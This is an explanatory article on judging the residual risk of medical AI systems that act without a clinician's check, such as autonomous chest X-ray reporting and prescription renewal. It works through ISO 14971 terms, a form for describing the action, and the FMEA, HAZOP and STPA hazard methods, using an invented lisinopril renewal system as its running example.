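# Assessing and justifying the residual risk of clinical actions that AI systems take without human verification

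## What it means for a medical AI system to act without a human check

An autonomous clinical action is a step in a patient's care that an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries out, or prevents, before any clinician has checked that particular decision. One program reads a chest X-ray as normal and files the report without a radiologist opening the image. Another follows a diabetic patient's glucose readings and raises the evening insulin dose. A third receives a request for more blood-pressure tablets, checks the patient's record and sends the renewal to the pharmacy, much as a programme in the US state of Utah allows. Most medical AI leaves the decision to a doctor, but regulators have begun to clear systems that do not. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European Union law, for software that signs off clearly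 normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

In the X-ray, insulin and tablet examples, the decision takes effect first, and a qualified person looks at it later or not at all. Engineers tested the software, a hospital chose it, and a doctor may have ordered the X-ray, but none of them checked this decision about this patient. Human verification means that a qualified person makes that check before the decision takes effect. The actions differ in how fast a mistake does damage. Too much insulin can injure someone within hours, while a tumour that the software missed does its harm over months.

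### Withholding care is an action too

When an AI system closes a hospital referral, a specialist will not see the patient. If the patient has cancer, closing the referral harms them, even though the system gave no drug and performed no procedure. Reporting a chest X-ray as normal can do harm in the same way, because its main effect is that nobody looks further.

The software can read the image correctly and still miss what the patient needs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who reads the request form along with the image can suggest the scan, but software that processes only the image lacks the information to do so.

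These errors are also hard to find afterwards. A patient who is told that all is well goes home, and months may pass before anyone connects a late diagnosis to the earlier report. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports will reveal these cases, because people seldom report incidents with medical devices.

A system that refuses by default can also harm patients. If the renewal system turns down a request and nobody follows up, the patient runs out of tablets and their blood pressure rises. Refusing protects the patient only when the system escalates the case to a human who then deals with it.

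### Four positions for the human

Published schemes grade the autonomy of medical devices in various ways, but the most important factor in judging risk is when, if ever, a clinician looks at the individual decision.

| Position of the clinician | When the clinician looks at the decision | How an AI error reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Takes advice | Before it takes effect; the clinician decides, with the AI output as one input among others | The clinician adopts the error |
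| Approves | Before it takes effect; the AI system drafts, and nothing happens until the clinician signs | The clinician lets the error through |
| Reviews afterwards | After it has taken effect | Directly; the review may cut the harm short |
| Does not review case by case | Never, apart from occasional samples | Directly; no routine step stops it |

Only the last two rows describe autonomous clinical actions.

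Chest X-rays provide an example of every row. Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, uses software that compares each radiologist's report with its own reading and sends an alert when the two disagree. These alerts are advice, and they are rare. *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, a case study by the software's maker, Oxipit, reports one every 30 to 60 days. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system whose output requires approval. The system returns a draft report in about three seconds, a radiologist pastes it into the reporting software and edits it, and a senior physician must sign the report before the hospital releases it.

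*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* examines a pilot at a clinic in Singapore in which the family doctor may act at once on an X-ray that the software has sorted as normal, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. The radiologist's review comes afterwards, but this is not a pure case of later review, because the family doctor can also look at the image and can ask for an early report when in doubt.

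For the last row, Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* defines autonomous reporting as software producing the final report "without any involvement from a human doctor". The company's product ChestLink does this only for X-rays that it classifies with high confidence as showing no abnormality, and leaves all others to the radiologist.

Real workflows do not always fit in one row. The Lithuanian clinic also runs ChestLink on the X-rays that people need for a job or a licence. The software clears about 80% of them, and the examining physician proceeds immediately. Reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, so a human formally approves each case, but the patient may have been declared healthy and left before the radiologist signs. A team has to classify its own system by what happens before the decision takes effect, which a signature does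 not reliably show.

The value of a later review depends on how quickly harm can occur. A day's delay rarely matters for a shadow on the lung, but it is far too long for an insulin dose. If a nurse reviews a system's insulin doses every morning, the patient has no human check overnight. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs, treats a device as autonomous if the human has no means to intervene in time.

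Some writers include liability in the definition of autonomy. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, call a system autonomous when it makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator assumes medical liability. Their example is a US-authorised system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease with no physician interpreting the result. Leaving liability out of the definition is clearer, because whether anyone checked a decision is a fact about the workflow, while who pays for a mistake is a separate question that many jurisdictions have not settled.

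### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, provides the vocabulary for describing what can go wrong. Six of its terms matter here, and one hypothetical case can illustrate them all. In this case, an AI system renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, and one of its patients takes lisinopril, a common drug of that kind. Lisinopril can raise the level of potassium in the blood, especially in people with poor kidney function.

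That effect on potassium is the *hazard*, a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* arises when a person is exposed to the hazard. In this example, the patient's kidney function has declined since the last blood test, but the record doesn't show it, and the system renews the tablets for three months. The *harm* is the injury, here a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

*Risk* is the probability that the harm occurs combined with how severe it is. The probability often becomes easier to estimate in two parts, as van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains:

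P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The overall probability of harm, P, is P1 multiplied by P2. Suppose one in 1,000 prescription renewals goes to a patient with undetected kidney failure, and one in 50 of those patients develops a heart rhythm disturbance that can be fatal. P is then 1 in 50,000 renewals.

A *risk control* is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. The team might bar the system from renewing lisinopril unless the record holds a kidney test from the past six months, and have it send every other request to a pharmacist. If this lowers P1 to 1 in 10,000 and leaves P2 unchanged, P falls to 1 in 500,000. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, which here combines that lower probability with the same severity as before.

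The same renewal could also cause milder harm, such as muscle weakness, in more patients. Van Vroonhoven advises teams to assess each kind of harm as a separate risk, because a milder injury that happens often can be a greater risk than the worst case.

This account has not treated the AI system's mistake as a hazard, which surprises many software teams. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute, explains that wrong information injures nobody directly but is a link in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. The guide also accepts a broader usage, in which any outward failure of a device that contributes to harm counts as a hazard, and considers both usages compatible with the standard. A team can use either if it does so consistently. Writing only "model error" in the hazard column is not enough, because it leaves open who gets hurt and how. Tracing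 the chain matters even more for an autonomous action, because a person no longer reads the wrong information before it can affect the patient.

The word "risk" can mislead. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a final draft of guidance on machine learning in medical devices, points out that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a meaning that suits business planning. A hospital that borrows a risk register from its IT department may therefore have a list of threats to the project that includes little about injuries to patients.

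### The sequence of ISO 14971

The standard arranges these ideas into a process that covers the whole life of a product. According to van Vroonhoven, the manufacturer begins with a plan that sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The team then records the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, identifies the events that could turn each hazard into a hazardous situation, and estimates the risks. It evaluates each estimate against the criteria in the plan. If a risk is too high, the team must control it, preferably with a design that rules out the hazardous situation, otherwise with protective measures such as alarms, and only as a last resort with warnings and training. It judges the residual risk of each hazard by the same criteria. If a risk is still too high and further control is impracticable, the team may try to show that the benefits outweigh it; if the benefits do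 not outweigh it, the team must change the device, narrow the intended use or abandon the project. The team then judges the overall residual risk, because several small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. The manufacturer reviews the whole process before release and keeps monitoring the device in use, where new information can reopen any earlier step.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. It also does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. According to its introduction, only a qualified practitioner who knows the individual patient's state of health can make some of those decisions. The standard thus assumes that someone downstream will weigh the remaining risk for each patient. An autonomous system takes over part of that weighing, and the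 manufacturer has to account for it. Warnings also do much less to reduce risk, since no clinician is there to read them when the system acts. ISO's 2025 draft lists the level of autonomy among the features that distinguish AI devices from older ones, and has a separate annex on it.

### Why teams want to drop the check, and why accuracy does not settle it

Staff shortages are the usual reason for letting an AI system act without a human check. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found the United Kingdom 32% short of consultant radiologists, or more than 2,300 full-time posts, and *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports a forecast shortfall of 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. The shortage also delays results, and AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reported from the same census that nearly one million scan results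 in England took longer than a month. Requiring a radiologist to approve the AI's output does little for the shortage or the delays, because each case still waits for a radiologist.

The human check may also do little good. Between 80% and 99% of the chest X-rays in screening programmes show no disease, and Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that reading so many normal images may make radiologists miss more abnormalities. A reviewer who sees the software get it right hundreds of times in a row is likely to start approving its results by habit. RAPS compares this to a driver who has stopped paying attention after a partly self-driving car has gone 100,000 kilometres without an accident. The value of the check depends largely on how well reviewers catch AI errors, which needs to be measured.

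The effect of removing a human check depends on how many of the software's errors the human catches. Suppose that a system misses 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays, and that a radiologist who reads after it catches four out of five of those. Together they miss 1 in 500. Without the radiologist, the miss rate is five times as high, although the software has not changed. If the radiologist instead approves by habit and catches only one missed case in ten, the two together miss 9 in 1,000, and removing the radiologist raises that only to 10 in 1,000. A case for removing the check therefore needs evidence about the humans' performance as well as the software's.

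The number of injured patients also depends on how common abnormalities are, not just on accuracy. Vasilev and colleagues pooled 11 studies and found that the software recognised 97.8% of abnormal chest X-rays. At that rate, it would miss about 99 cases in every 10,000 people if 45% of images were abnormal, and fewer than one if 0.2% were.

The human check also helps hospitals notice when a system gets worse, a benefit that no accuracy figure measures. This can happen when scanners or the mix of patients change, and hospitals find out partly because radiologists keep disagreeing with the system. Nash and colleagues note that the usual audits of disagreements are no longer possible once radiologists stop reading the images. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal, which would monitor the system but would not protect patients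 outside the sample. Gefter, an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, says that autonomous use would need reliable, continuous, real-time detection of such decline, and that no method yet offers it.

The radiologists' work also changes, because the software takes the easy cases and leaves them the subtle and complicated ones. Nash and colleagues expect this to tire them, which could lead to more errors on X-rays that the software never cleared. Those errors should be counted among the harms of removing the check, though no test of the software will show them. Patients also seem to distinguish between using AI and removing the human check. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

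## Describing the action

A team cannot estimate the risk of an autonomous clinical action until it has written down exactly what the action is. "Automates routine refills" is too vague. It could describe a program that drafts renewals for a doctor to sign or one that sends them straight to the pharmacy, and the drug could be a skin cream or a blood thinner.

In one such system, when an adult with high blood pressure asks for more lisinopril, the software checks the patient's record. Unless it finds a listed reason to stop, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for another 90 days at the same dose, and no clinician looks at the request.

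A doctor or pharmacist can start looking for hazards from this description. Lisinopril can injure or kill a developing fetus, and the US label, which DrugCentral reproduces, warns that the drug should be stopped as soon as a doctor detects a pregnancy, so the software needs a way to learn that a patient is pregnant. The label's section on interactions calls for frequent potassium tests in patients who take a potassium-sparing diuretic, a type of water tablet, so the software also needs to know about other drugs. If a hospital stopped the lisinopril last month and nobody updated the clinic's medication list, the software would restart it. A reader could not find these hazards from the description "automates routine refills", because "routine" implies that someone has already ruled them out.

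Clinicians' opinions of such systems also depend on what the system prescribes and to whom. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers whether they would support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. For new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or lower.

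### A form for the description

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their approaches, published a good starting point in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The document contains a table of 15 features and a model sentence with blanks for the medical purpose, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs and outputs. The table has no row for three features that matter more when no clinician checks the action first: the number of decisions, the time before anyone notices an error, and whether anyone can undo the action.

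*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The dental version covers the setting, patients, procedure and contraindications, and adds a "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still reverse the action. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, but the window is useful to include in a description of the action.

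The form below combines these elements. The system, limits and numbers in its right-hand column are invented.

| Field | Reason for the field | Entry for the invented lisinopril system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shows who or what starts the process | The patient requests a renewal in the clinic's app |
| Eligible patients | Evidence from one group may not hold for another | Adults who take lisinopril for high blood pressure and have had the same dose for six months |
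| Exclusions | Identifies people for whom the action is too dangerous | Pregnancy, heart failure or a potassium-sparing diuretic in the record; latest potassium above 5.0 mmol/L; latest eGFR, a measure of kidney function, below 60 |
| Inputs and their source | The system cannot react to information it never receives | Diagnoses, medication list, latest blood pressure and latest blood results, all from the clinic's own record |
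| Decision | Shows which choice a clinician no longer makes | Renew or escalate; the system cannot change the drug or the dose |
| Act and recipient | Shows where an error goes next | A 90-day prescription goes electronically to the patient's pharmacy |
| When it takes effect | Sets the deadline for human verification | Within a minute of the request |
| Time to notice an error | Limits what a later review can prevent | Possibly months, because high potassium often causes no symptoms |
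| Whether it can be undone | Separates errors that cost a phone call from permanent ones | The clinic can cancel until the patient collects the tablets; after that it can only tell the patient to stop |
| Later checks by others | Another person may still catch the error | No clinician reviews the renewal; a pharmacist dispenses, and sees the dose and other prescriptions but no blood results |
| Conditions for escalation | Keeps doubtful cases from ending in a guess | Any exclusion, missing result or contradiction in the record; a clinician at the clinic answers within two working days |
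| Model version | Test results apply to the version that the team tested | Version 1.0, with no automatic updates |
| Expected volume | Turns an error rate into a number of patients | 20,000 requests a year, of which 2% (400) are unsafe |

An unsafe request is one that a careful clinician with full information would refuse or refer. In the example, the reasons include failing kidneys, high potassium and pregnancy. The figure of 400 counts requests before the system sorts them. Some will be clearly unsafe from the record, and the exclusions will stop them. But if a woman learned last week that she is pregnant and has not told the clinic, no exclusion can stop her request unless the system has a way to find out.

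The completed form also reveals a fault. The system relies on the latest blood results, but no entry limits their age, so a normal kidney test from five years ago would pass. IMDRF advises teams to categorise the risk of software before they add risk controls, and the same order works here. The team first describes the system as it stands, including faults like this one, then looks for hazards, and then revises the form to include the controls.

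### The fields that teams get wrong

The decision field should list every outcome, including those in which nothing seems to happen. IMDRF gives the example of software that searches health records for people with prediabetes. The system looks supervised because clinicians review everyone above the software's threshold, but the software alone makes the decision for people below it, and clinicians never hear about them.

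The entry should record what each person can see and what they have the authority to stop, because later checks are easy to overstate. The pharmacist in the example handles every prescription before the patient takes a tablet, but what they see is a valid prescription for a familiar drug at a familiar dose. They may spot a clash with another medicine, but they have no means of spotting failing kidneys, so their check is not human verification of the renewal. If the pharmacist had to open the blood results and approve each renewal, the software would only be drafting prescriptions, and the action would no longer be autonomous.

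The entry for escalation should be more specific than "when uncertain". LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system should act alone only when its confidence passes a set threshold, and that this confidence must be calibrated, so that about 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are right. They also distinguish between two causes of uncertainty, evidence that favours no single treatment and a system that has seen too few similar patients. In their survey, clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options when the evidence was divided, but moved towards wanting no AI recommendation when the system lacked experience. The entry should therefore also cover what the clinician receives when the system escalates.

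Fixed exclusions and questions to the patient have to catch the undisclosed pregnancy. A confidence threshold would not, because the system can be confident about an incomplete record. The human's response time also matters. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, accept some delay when a system asks for help, if the delay suits the task. Two working days may be fine for a patient with a week of tablets left, but not for one who took the last tablet this morning.

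A product with several functions, such as an app that renews lisinopril and also answers questions about side effects, needs a form for each function. RAPS calls a device "hybrid" if a human controls some of its functions but not others. Both Shujaat and IMDRF recommend assessing a product's functions separately.

### What a level of autonomy leaves out

Developers often describe a system by its level of autonomy instead. Several published schemes define such levels, but for different purposes and with different meanings for the same words.

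The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the codes that US doctors use to report and bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, helps people word those codes by sorting software into three classes. Assistive software provides relevant data without scores or conclusions. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but no independent interpretation. Autonomous software reaches its own conclusions, and has three levels:

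- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor decides whether to follow it.
- **Level II:** the software gives people a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

Level I software is "autonomous" in this scheme even though it only gives advice. At Level II, the action goes ahead even if the doctor never opens the alert and so has verified nothing. The lisinopril system and one that adjusts insulin overnight both come closest to Level III, although the insulin system can cause harm much sooner. Software that files a normal X-ray report fits none of the levels well, because it starts no treatment.

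The wording also changes between editions. In AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), Level II software "may require" a doctor's action before anything happens, but the 2026 text drops that phrase, so a team that writes "Level II" should add the edition. The scheme does suit its own purpose, which is billing. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified with it, in fields that include insulin dosing. But a safety reviewer cannot tell from a billing class which patients the system treats, how many it treats, or how soon an error would be noticed.

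Bitterman and colleagues proposed five levels in 2020, modelled on those for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists them as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The levels depend on who monitors the patient and responds, who is available as a backup, and how narrow the system's medical field and population are. These criteria are closer to what a risk assessment needs, but the example is still hard to place because a clinician is the backup for requests the system escalates but not for those it approves. The levels also leave out whether anyone can undo an error and how many patients the system handles. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects instead that "autonomy" itself is hard to define, because the algorithms depend heavily on the many people who shaped their instructions.

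IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: autonomous, conditionally autonomous, supervised and non-autonomous. The lisinopril system is conditionally autonomous because it acts alone on some requests and hands over the rest. IMDRF treats the degree of autonomy as only one of 15 features and states that its paper is neither a checklist nor a way of classifying devices, so considering the degree without the other 14 features would misuse the paper.

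Refining the levels of autonomy would not make them a measure of risk. Festor and colleagues point out that a level means something only for a particular task and setting, since a robot that mows a lawn badly does far less damage than a car that drifts out of its lane. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, takes a more useful approach. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, carrying it out and monitoring the result. In the example, the software selects and carries out the renewal, and nobody monitors the result until the next blood test.

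### How a description drifts, and how to notice

A series of small, sensible changes can make a description out of date. Suppose the invented system works well for six months, and the clinic adds losartan, another blood-pressure drug. It then makes patients with heart failure eligible. The supplier installs a newer model, and the clinic starts to accept readings from patients' home blood-pressure monitors. The phrase "automates routine refills" is still true, so anyone relying on it would not notice the changes. But the completed form is now wrong about the eligible patients, the exclusions, the inputs, the model version and probably the volume.

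Any of these changes can alter the risk. In the trials cited on the lisinopril label, which Medthority reproduces, high potassium occurred in 2.2% of patients treated for high blood pressure and 4.8% of those treated for heart failure, so evidence from the original patients would understate the danger to the new ones. A new model may make different mistakes even if its overall accuracy is the same. IMDRF discusses a case similar to the home monitors, in which software for Parkinson's disease takes its measurements from a consumer wearable, and the software's developer may have no control over how the wearable performs. The number of unsafe requests can also grow with volume. If the added drugs and patients triple the requests to 60,000 a year and 2% are still unsafe, the system will receive 1,200 unsafe requests a year instead of 400.

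Drift can also happen when nobody changes the system. Doctors who trust the renewals may call fewer patients in for blood tests, so that more of the requests come from people with undetected kidney disease. If the unsafe share rises from 2% to 4%, 800 of the 20,000 requests each year will be unsafe instead of 400. Only regularly checking a sample of requests, and comparing the unsafe share with the 2% on the form, would reveal the rise.

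A well-written limit is one that a change to the system visibly breaks. Vague limits stretch to fit whatever the system has become:

| Limit that stretches | Limit that breaks |
|---|---|
| Low-risk blood-pressure drugs | Lisinopril tablets of 10, 20 and 40 mg; every other product goes to a clinician |
| Stable patients | Same dose for six months, and no exclusion on the dated list |
| Data from the health record | Only the named fields in the clinic's own record; a new source needs a new form |
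| The current model | Version 1.0; the software stops if the version number differs |
| About 20,000 requests a year | The team reviews the form if any month brings more than 2,000 requests |

Wherever possible, the software should enforce these limits, because a busy clinic will not reread a document before each renewal. Anything not on the list should go to a human by default, so that adding a drug takes a deliberate decision by a named person. The version entry has to cover every part that can change the system's decisions, including the written rules, the drug database and any model that another company hosts and might update without notice. If each prescription also lists the number of the form in force when the system issued it, an auditor can sort errors by form and find the change that came before them.

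## Finding how the action can cause harm, and reducing it

The completed form describes what the lisinopril system does when everything goes to plan. To find hazards, the team has to work out how the plan could fail and how it could harm a patient even if it succeeds. Safety engineers have several methods for this, and three suit an autonomous clinical action. A team that uses only one of the three will probably miss hazards.

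### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a process one step at a time. The team lists the steps, asks how each could fail, works out what the failure would do to the patient, and looks for its causes and for anything that would reveal it in time. Part of the analysis for the lisinopril system might look like this:

| Step | How it can fail | Effect on the patient |
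|---|---|---|
| Match the request to a record | The software opens the record of another patient with the same name | The patient gets tablets on the strength of someone else's blood results |
| Read the latest blood results | The link to the laboratory is down, and the software uses an older stored result | This week's high potassium has no effect on the decision |
| Apply the exclusions | A doctor typed "heart failure" as a note instead of choosing the code | A patient whom the team meant to exclude gets a renewal |
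| Send the prescription | The pharmacy's computer rejects the message and alerts nobody | The patient runs out of tablets |
| Escalate | The case goes to the inbox of a doctor on leave | The patient waits, then runs out of tablets |

Most teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The product can hide how severe a failure is. A failure that scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for detection gets 72, and so does one that scores 3, 6 and 4. The first might kill someone and the second might cause a few days of dizziness, so the team should look at severity separately before it ranks the failures.

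FMEA takes a lot of time and depends on the experience of the people doing it. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers asked four models to propose failures in the workflow of a radiotherapy planning tool. AI tools for hazard analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) analyses their hazards, and lists a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the results. A model's suggestions can add to the team's list of failures, but someone who knows the clinic still has to check them.

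The larger weakness of FMEA is that it starts from a failed step, so it can miss harm that occurs when no step fails. For example, the hospital stopped the patient's lisinopril, but the clinic's medication list stayed the same. The clinic may have filed the hospital's letter correctly and had no procedure that required anyone to update the list. The software then reads the list correctly and renews a drug that a doctor stopped.

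### Guidewords

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each thing that passes from one part of the system to another, such as a message or a dose, and applies a fixed list of words to it. The words make people consider departures from the plan that they would not otherwise think of. Here is the result for one message, the prescription that the software sends to the pharmacy:

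| Guideword | What could happen | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The software closes the request without renewing or escalating it | Treatment stops and nobody at the clinic knows |
| Wrong | The prescription has the dose from before last week's hospital stay | Blood pressure drops too far and the patient falls |
| Early | The prescription goes out while yesterday's blood sample is still at the laboratory | The patient keeps taking lisinopril with high potassium |
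| Late | The prescription arrives after the patient's last tablet | Blood pressure rises |
| Duplicated | The app loses its connection and sends the request twice | The patient collects two boxes and takes tablets from both |

A step-by-step review could easily miss the early prescription, because the latest result on file is normal and the software reads it correctly. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) describes two efforts to adapt HAZOP for AI. Molloy and McDermid used an adapted HAZOP to derive safety requirements, and Jia and colleagues combined a variant called SHARD with a statistical method that learns how events depend on one another.

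Guidewords work less well when the message is exactly what the designers intended. For example, none of the five words clearly matches a correct prescription that arrives once and on time, but for a patient who should no longer take the drug.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the outcomes that the team wants to prevent and works down. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed it in the late 2000s for accidents in which every component works but the combination is dangerous. It has four steps, which look like this for the lisinopril system:

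1. **Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them.** One loss is a patient's death or serious injury. One hazard is a patient taking lisinopril when it is unsafe for them.
2. **Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.** The software controls the supply of tablets. So do the family doctor, the hospital and the pharmacist, and the patient decides whether to take them. Blood results, letters and the patient's own reports provide the feedback.
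3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The team asks in which circumstances each action would be dangerous.
4. **Explain how each could come about.** The team looks for missing or late feedback, wrong assumptions and two controllers working against each other.

The third step uses four questions, here applied to the action "renew":

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| When is it dangerous to do this? | The software renews after the patient's kidneys have failed |
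| When is it dangerous not to? | The software refuses a stable patient who took the last tablet this morning |
| When is the timing or order dangerous? | The software renews before the clinic has read the hospital's letter |
| When is it dangerous to stop too soon or go on too long? | The software renews every 90 days for three years, and no clinician sees the patient |

Hazards like the one in the last row justify the extra work. Each renewal might be correct, but the doctor who used to renew the tablets also noticed when a blood test was due and booked it, and nobody does that now. The team can address this with a rule for the whole clinic, for example that a patient must see a clinician after four automatic renewals.

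The results of STPA depend on what the team includes in its diagram. Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps doctors diagnose, and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. They left out poor data and algorithm failures to concentrate on how the clinician and the software interact. One of the unsafe actions they found is a clinician failing to review the software's output properly. An autonomous system has no such clinician, so a team assessing one cannot reuse their list and has to redraw the diagram to include the patient, the pharmacist and the hospital.

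STPA may not make the older methods unnecessary, as some engineers think it does, because a team looking at a diagram of doctors and hospitals may never consider a fault as specific as a lost connection that duplicates a message. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* reports that people often describe STPA as covering every cause the traditional techniques find, plus others, but adds that it still needs adapting to the task. A sensible order is STPA while the design can still change, then guidewords for each message, then FMEA for the software and its connections. Radiotherapy teams already combine methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, which trace one bad outcome back through the combinations of events that could produce it, and nine of them also used FMEA. Six studies in the review used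 STPA.

Who does the analysis probably matters as much as which method they use. ISO's February 2026 draft on machine learning in medical devices calls for people who understand the model, the data, IT, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. They also need to return to the analysis after launch. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that began before the hospital had treated anyone with the new machine, when no one on the team had experience of such treatment. The team used what it learned in the first year to improve the analysis.

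### A sepsis system, and what its data left out

The University of York and Imperial College London carried out one of the more detailed published analyses of a treatment system, the AI Clinician. This experimental program recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of the two treatments.

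Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used AMLAS, a University of York method that traces the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its machine-learning component. Experts defined four dangerous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each of two treatments. These included leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made these choices at 984,269 decision points from an American intensive care database. The AI made the dangerous choice less often than doctors in three scenarios, and there was no significant difference in the fourth.

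When blood pressure was very low, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 53.7% of the decision points. The database does not give their reasons. Some of these patients were probably dying and their doctors had stopped active treatment, even though the researchers tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The study did not measure whether patients fared better after the "safe" choices. It is therefore much stronger evidence that the four scenarios are a way to find hazards than that the AI was safer.

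The missing information can also mislead the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that a patient loses in ways no machine records. The AI may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

### What the human check used to catch

Clinicians catch many problems that nobody told them to look for, and those checks are in no written procedure. A team that removes the human has to find them first. The best way is to sit beside the people who handle renewals now, and to ask after every refusal or hesitation what prompted it. Old refusals are useful too, especially those with a handwritten reason. For the lisinopril system, this might produce the following list:

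| What the clinician notices | What can happen when no clinician looks |
|---|---|
| The request does not fit the person | A son orders tablets through his mother's account and takes them himself |
| The record looks out of date | The software restarts a drug that the hospital stopped |
| A number cannot be right | Someone typed a potassium of 5.8 as 0.58, which passes because the rule only stops values above 5.0 |
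| A remark suggests a side effect | A patient mentions swollen lips, possibly the start of a dangerous reaction to lisinopril, and the software ignores the remark |
| The patient is in distress | A patient writes that they cannot go on, and receives a three-month supply that they could use for an overdose |

For each row, the team can give the software the missing information, ask the patient for it, or send such cases to a human. The potassium rule needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, which a programmer can add in a few minutes. The last two rows are harder because the system described on the form does not process messages. The simplest solution is to escalate any request that comes with a message.

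### Hazards that come with machine learning

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that teams must supplement them where machine learning does the perceiving or deciding. Suppose the lisinopril system uses fixed rules to apply the exclusions and a model trained on 50,000 past renewals to estimate whether a doctor would have refused the request.

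The model may do badly on patients unlike those it learned from. In an interview for *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024), Jos van Vroonhoven, who leads the ISO working group on the subject, calls this problem a "hidden selection" in the data. For example, a hospital may have collected its data mainly from elderly people without the developers knowing. If few of the 50,000 renewals were for people over 85, the model will still produce an estimate for a woman of 92, and the estimate may not show how little data it is based on. The model also learned from doctors' decisions, so if doctors regularly overlooked a problem, the model will probably overlook it too.

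Inputs can change after testing. If the laboratory adopts a new formula for eGFR, the same blood sample gives a different result, and some patients cross the limit of 60 although their kidneys haven't changed. The software reports no error. In its draft, ISO asks manufacturers to include such "silent" failures when they judge the overall residual risk.

An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. Suppose the system wrongly renews 20 of the 400 unsafe requests a year, a miss rate of 5%. If 40 of the 400 come from patients whose care is spread over several hospitals, and 10 of the 20 errors affect them, their miss rate is 25%, while everyone else's is under 3%. ISO's draft suggests testing for bias by changing only the age or sex in a patient's record and comparing the system's results. This shows whether the system treats otherwise identical records differently,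 but it would not reveal the problem in this example, where the records have gaps, so the team also has to count real errors by group.

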